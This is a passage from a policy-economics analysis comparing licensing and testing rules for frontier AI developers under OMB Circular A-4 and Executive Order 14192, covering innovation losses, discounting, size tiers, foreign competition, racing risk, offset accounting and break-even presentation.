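This argument has two limits. Investors may be covering some of the cost of running models, in which case the true margin is smaller than it looks and could be negative. Also, a challenger that never enters doesn't spend $1 billion on chips and engineers, so society can use them for something else. The agency should subtract those savings from buyers' losses.

The innovation figures are even less certain. If an incumbent would have made the same advance a year after the challenger, buyers lose only a year's use of it. If counting only that year cut both innovation losses by nine-tenths, licensing would lead again, by $2.85 billion to $2.52 billion.

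The ranking can also depend on when the innovation losses arrive. The 2003 circular tells agencies to discount future effects at both 3% and 7% a year. If the losses arrive ten years after the other costs and benefits, testing leads licensing by $2.26 billion to $2.21 billion at 3%, but licensing leads by $2.44 billion to $2.36 billion at 7%. At the 2% default rate in the 2023 version, testing would lead.

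Economists don't agree that more competition always means more innovation. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion et al., 2005) found that innovation in British industries was highest at moderate levels of competition. Companies with no close rivals had little reason to improve, while very intense competition reduced the reward for improving. Frontier AI has few companies, but they are close rivals, so it is hard to tell whether more competition would increase or reduce innovation.

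### Size tiers and foreign developers

Lighter duties for small developers would shrink the losses from both options. If size tiers halved the price rises and the innovation losses, deadweight loss would fall by three-quarters. Licensing would then rank above testing, at $2.64 billion compared with $2.39 billion. An agency that compares only the versions without tiers may therefore be choosing between two inferior rules.

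But exempt developers can also cause harm. If the tiers lowered the amount of harm each rule prevents by more than about a quarter, testing would rank first again. The actual reduction is probably smaller because most small developers are behind the frontier, but it might not be if a small developer published the weights of a frontier model.

Foreign developers limit how far prices can rise. If Chinese open-weight models halved the price rises but left the innovation losses unchanged, the net benefits of testing and licensing would be almost equal, at $2.19 billion and $2.14 billion. However, some buyers would have switched to models that an American licence might not cover. Licensing's net benefit falls by $0.2 billion for each percentage point of harm it no longer averts.

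The 2003 circular also has agencies focus on costs and benefits to Americans, so it matters where the profits go. If licensing moved $5 billion a year of American spending to foreign developers, and a fifth of that was profit, $1 billion a year in profit would go abroad. The agency should count that as a cost.

The same principle can work in the opposite direction. Suppose a quarter of the $200 billion comes from customers abroad. A 5% price rise would cost them about $2.5 billion a year, and a 2% rise about $1 billion. If an agency counted these sums as gains to Americans, licensing would rank well ahead. This is a poor reason to license AI models, because the gain comes from weak competition at foreigners' expense, and those customers are the most free to switch to a Chinese model. An agency that includes the gain should list it separately so that readers can subtract it.

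### Does competition make AI safer or more dangerous?

The most doubtful assumption in the example so far may be that lost competition affects prices and innovation but not safety. Competition could raise L by making developers hurry, or lower it by making the world less dependent on any one developer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known model of the first danger. Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and more care makes it slower. The team with the best combination of skill and haste wins, and the less careful it has been, the greater the chance of disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Hostility between teams can also increase it, because each team then cares more about stopping the others from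 winning.

The teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions. Disclosure mandates could therefore increase risk-taking, since a report that helps the public judge a model may also help rivals see how far behind they are.

But the model assumes that the winner takes everything. Real AI companies share a market, and one that releases a dangerous model may lose customers to a safer rival or have to pay damages. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that such incentives encourage safety, but that competition can still lead companies to spend less on it than would be best for society.

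Economists have a similar debate about banking, with better evidence. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that competition had made American banks less valuable, so they had less to lose if they failed and took more risks. This fits the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer with few assets has little reason to be careful. But John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that banks with little competition charge more for loans, which can push their borrowers into riskier projects. Economists have found support for both views, so it's hard to be confident about how competition affects risk-taking in AI, where there are far fewer companies to study.

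More developers could also mean more danger. If each developer has an independent 0.1% chance per year of releasing a model that causes a disaster, the chance that at least one of ten developers does so is about 1% per year. This is less of a concern for newcomers behind the frontier.

On the other hand, having more developers could reduce harm because fewer customers would depend on each one. Suppose one developer's model runs fraud checks for every bank, with a 1% yearly chance of a failure that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If ten equal developers replace it, and their models each have the same 1% chance of failing independently, each failure affects a tenth of the banks. If harm is proportional to the number of banks affected, each failure costs $10 billion and the expected harm is unchanged. But harm may grow faster than that, because ten affected banks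 in a hundred can often get help from the other ninety. If harm grows with the square of the share affected, each failure costs $1 billion and the expected harm falls to $0.1 billion a year.

Dan Geer and colleagues made this argument about Microsoft in 2003, when a single flaw in Windows could expose most of the world's computers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found a subtler version of the problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Employers who all use the same hiring algorithm can end up with worse employees overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the ones they would otherwise use. But having many sellers doesn't guarantee that their products have different flaws, because ten startups that adapt the same open-weight model would share its flaws.

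Which effect is stronger probably depends on the danger. One reckless release can be enough for a biological attack or loss of control, so the racing model seems more relevant to the catastrophes that frontier laws mainly address. Dependence matters more for outages and common security flaws. Overall, extra competition at the frontier seems somewhat more likely to increase catastrophic risk than to reduce it, but nobody has measured either effect.

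Testing leads by only $0.21 billion, or about 1% of L, so a very small effect could change the ranking in this example. If licensing slowed a race between developers and averted just over 1% more of the expected harm, it would lead again. If licensing instead made the country more dependent on a few companies and increased harm by 1%, testing's lead would roughly double. The agency would also have to check that its 20% estimate for licensing didn't already include the benefit of slower releases, to avoid counting it twice.

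### Does lost competition count towards the cost allowance?

A rule has to satisfy Executive Order 14192 as well as Circular A-4. The order requires an agency to offset the cost of a new rule with savings from repealing old ones, and to keep its total within the allowance that OMB sets. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, explained which costs count.

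Clark doesn't mention lost competition by name. He writes that a rule that only transfers money generally needs no offset, but that if a transfer distorts a market, the agency may have to offset any cost that is more than trivial. By that reasoning, the total would include the $0.25 billion in deadweight loss but not the $10 billion in extra profits from licensing.

Lost innovation should count too if the agency can put a dollar value on it. But OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* records costs and savings as present values in dollars, so a loss that an agency only describes in words presumably adds nothing to the total. An agency near its limit therefore has a reason not to estimate the loss in dollars. In the example, licensing would need $2.05 billion in offsets if the agency put a dollar value on everything, and $0.8 billion if it counted only the direct cost.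 Testing would need $0.84 billion and $0.4 billion, respectively.

The allowance doesn't count averted harm. Clark reminds agencies that they must still weigh benefits against costs under Executive Order 12866, so the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* slightly overstates the change when it argues that the order effectively replaces a benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and savings. A rule now has to pass both tests, so an agency with a tight allowance might choose disclosure, which needs only $0.05 billion in offsets, even though it has the lowest net benefit of the four.

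Clark limits the national security exception to rules whose benefit-cost analysis shows that better security is their main direct benefit. For a binding regulation, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is good cause to skip notice and comment. Regulations under the July FRONTIER Act would have to go through notice and comment, so they probably wouldn't qualify. The exception for rules required by statute fits them better, since Clark defines such a rule as one for which Congress has set both an explicit duty and an explicit deadline. The bill's 180-day deadlines seem to meet that description.

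### How to present a ranking that flips

Break-even analysis is the standard tool when an agency can't price something important. In the 2003 circular, OMB describes it as calculating how large an unpriced cost would have to be to reduce the rule's net benefit to zero. It doesn't help much here, because both licensing and testing are better than no rule when L is $20 billion. Licensing is better than no rule as long as L is above $10.25 billion, and testing is as long as L is above $5.6 billion.

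The 2023 version took a more useful approach, which was to calculate how large an unpriced effect would have to be for a different option to rank first. OMB also suggested using this method for catastrophes, by calculating how much an option would have to reduce the chance of a disaster to justify its cost. An agency can do both under the 2003 text, which already recommends looking for "switch points", the values at which a conclusion changes.

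With two unknowns, the answer is a line instead of a single point. Let D be the extra innovation loss from licensing compared with testing, in billions of dollars a year. Licensing leads when:

L > 12.2 + 20D

If licensing reduces innovation no more than testing does, it ranks first once expected harm exceeds $12.2 billion. If it causes an extra $1 billion in lost innovation, expected harm must exceed $32.2 billion. A reader who thinks the agency has misjudged the expected harm or the lost innovation can substitute another figure and see which option ranks first.

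The 2003 circular also requires a formal analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects of more than $1 billion a year, and every ranking in the example involves sums of that size. The agency would give a range of values for the price rises, the innovation losses and L, and calculate how often each option came first and by how much. It should also report the average net benefits, because an option that usually comes last can still have the highest average, as licensing did when there was a 10% chance of $200 billion in harm.

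The summary that officials read should show the ranking with and without the innovation losses, along with the break-even point. In the example, it could state that testing leads if expected harm is $20 billion a year, that licensing leads above about $24 billion, and that the evidence doesn't show which case applies. The $10 billion that buyers would pay incumbents should be on a separate line. It doesn't affect net benefits, but buyers would want to know about it, as would anyone who suspected that incumbents had asked for the rule.

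The agency should also try to design a better option before choosing between two close ones. If a firm deadline for decisions cut licensing's innovation loss from $1.0 billion to $0.7 billion, its net benefit would rise to $2.25 billion, more than that of testing. If no such change worked, the two options would be close to tied, because the $0.21 billion gap between them rests on guesses about innovation. OMB's presumption against entry controls would then favour testing, because the agency would struggle to show that a licence was indispensable when another option did about as well without one.
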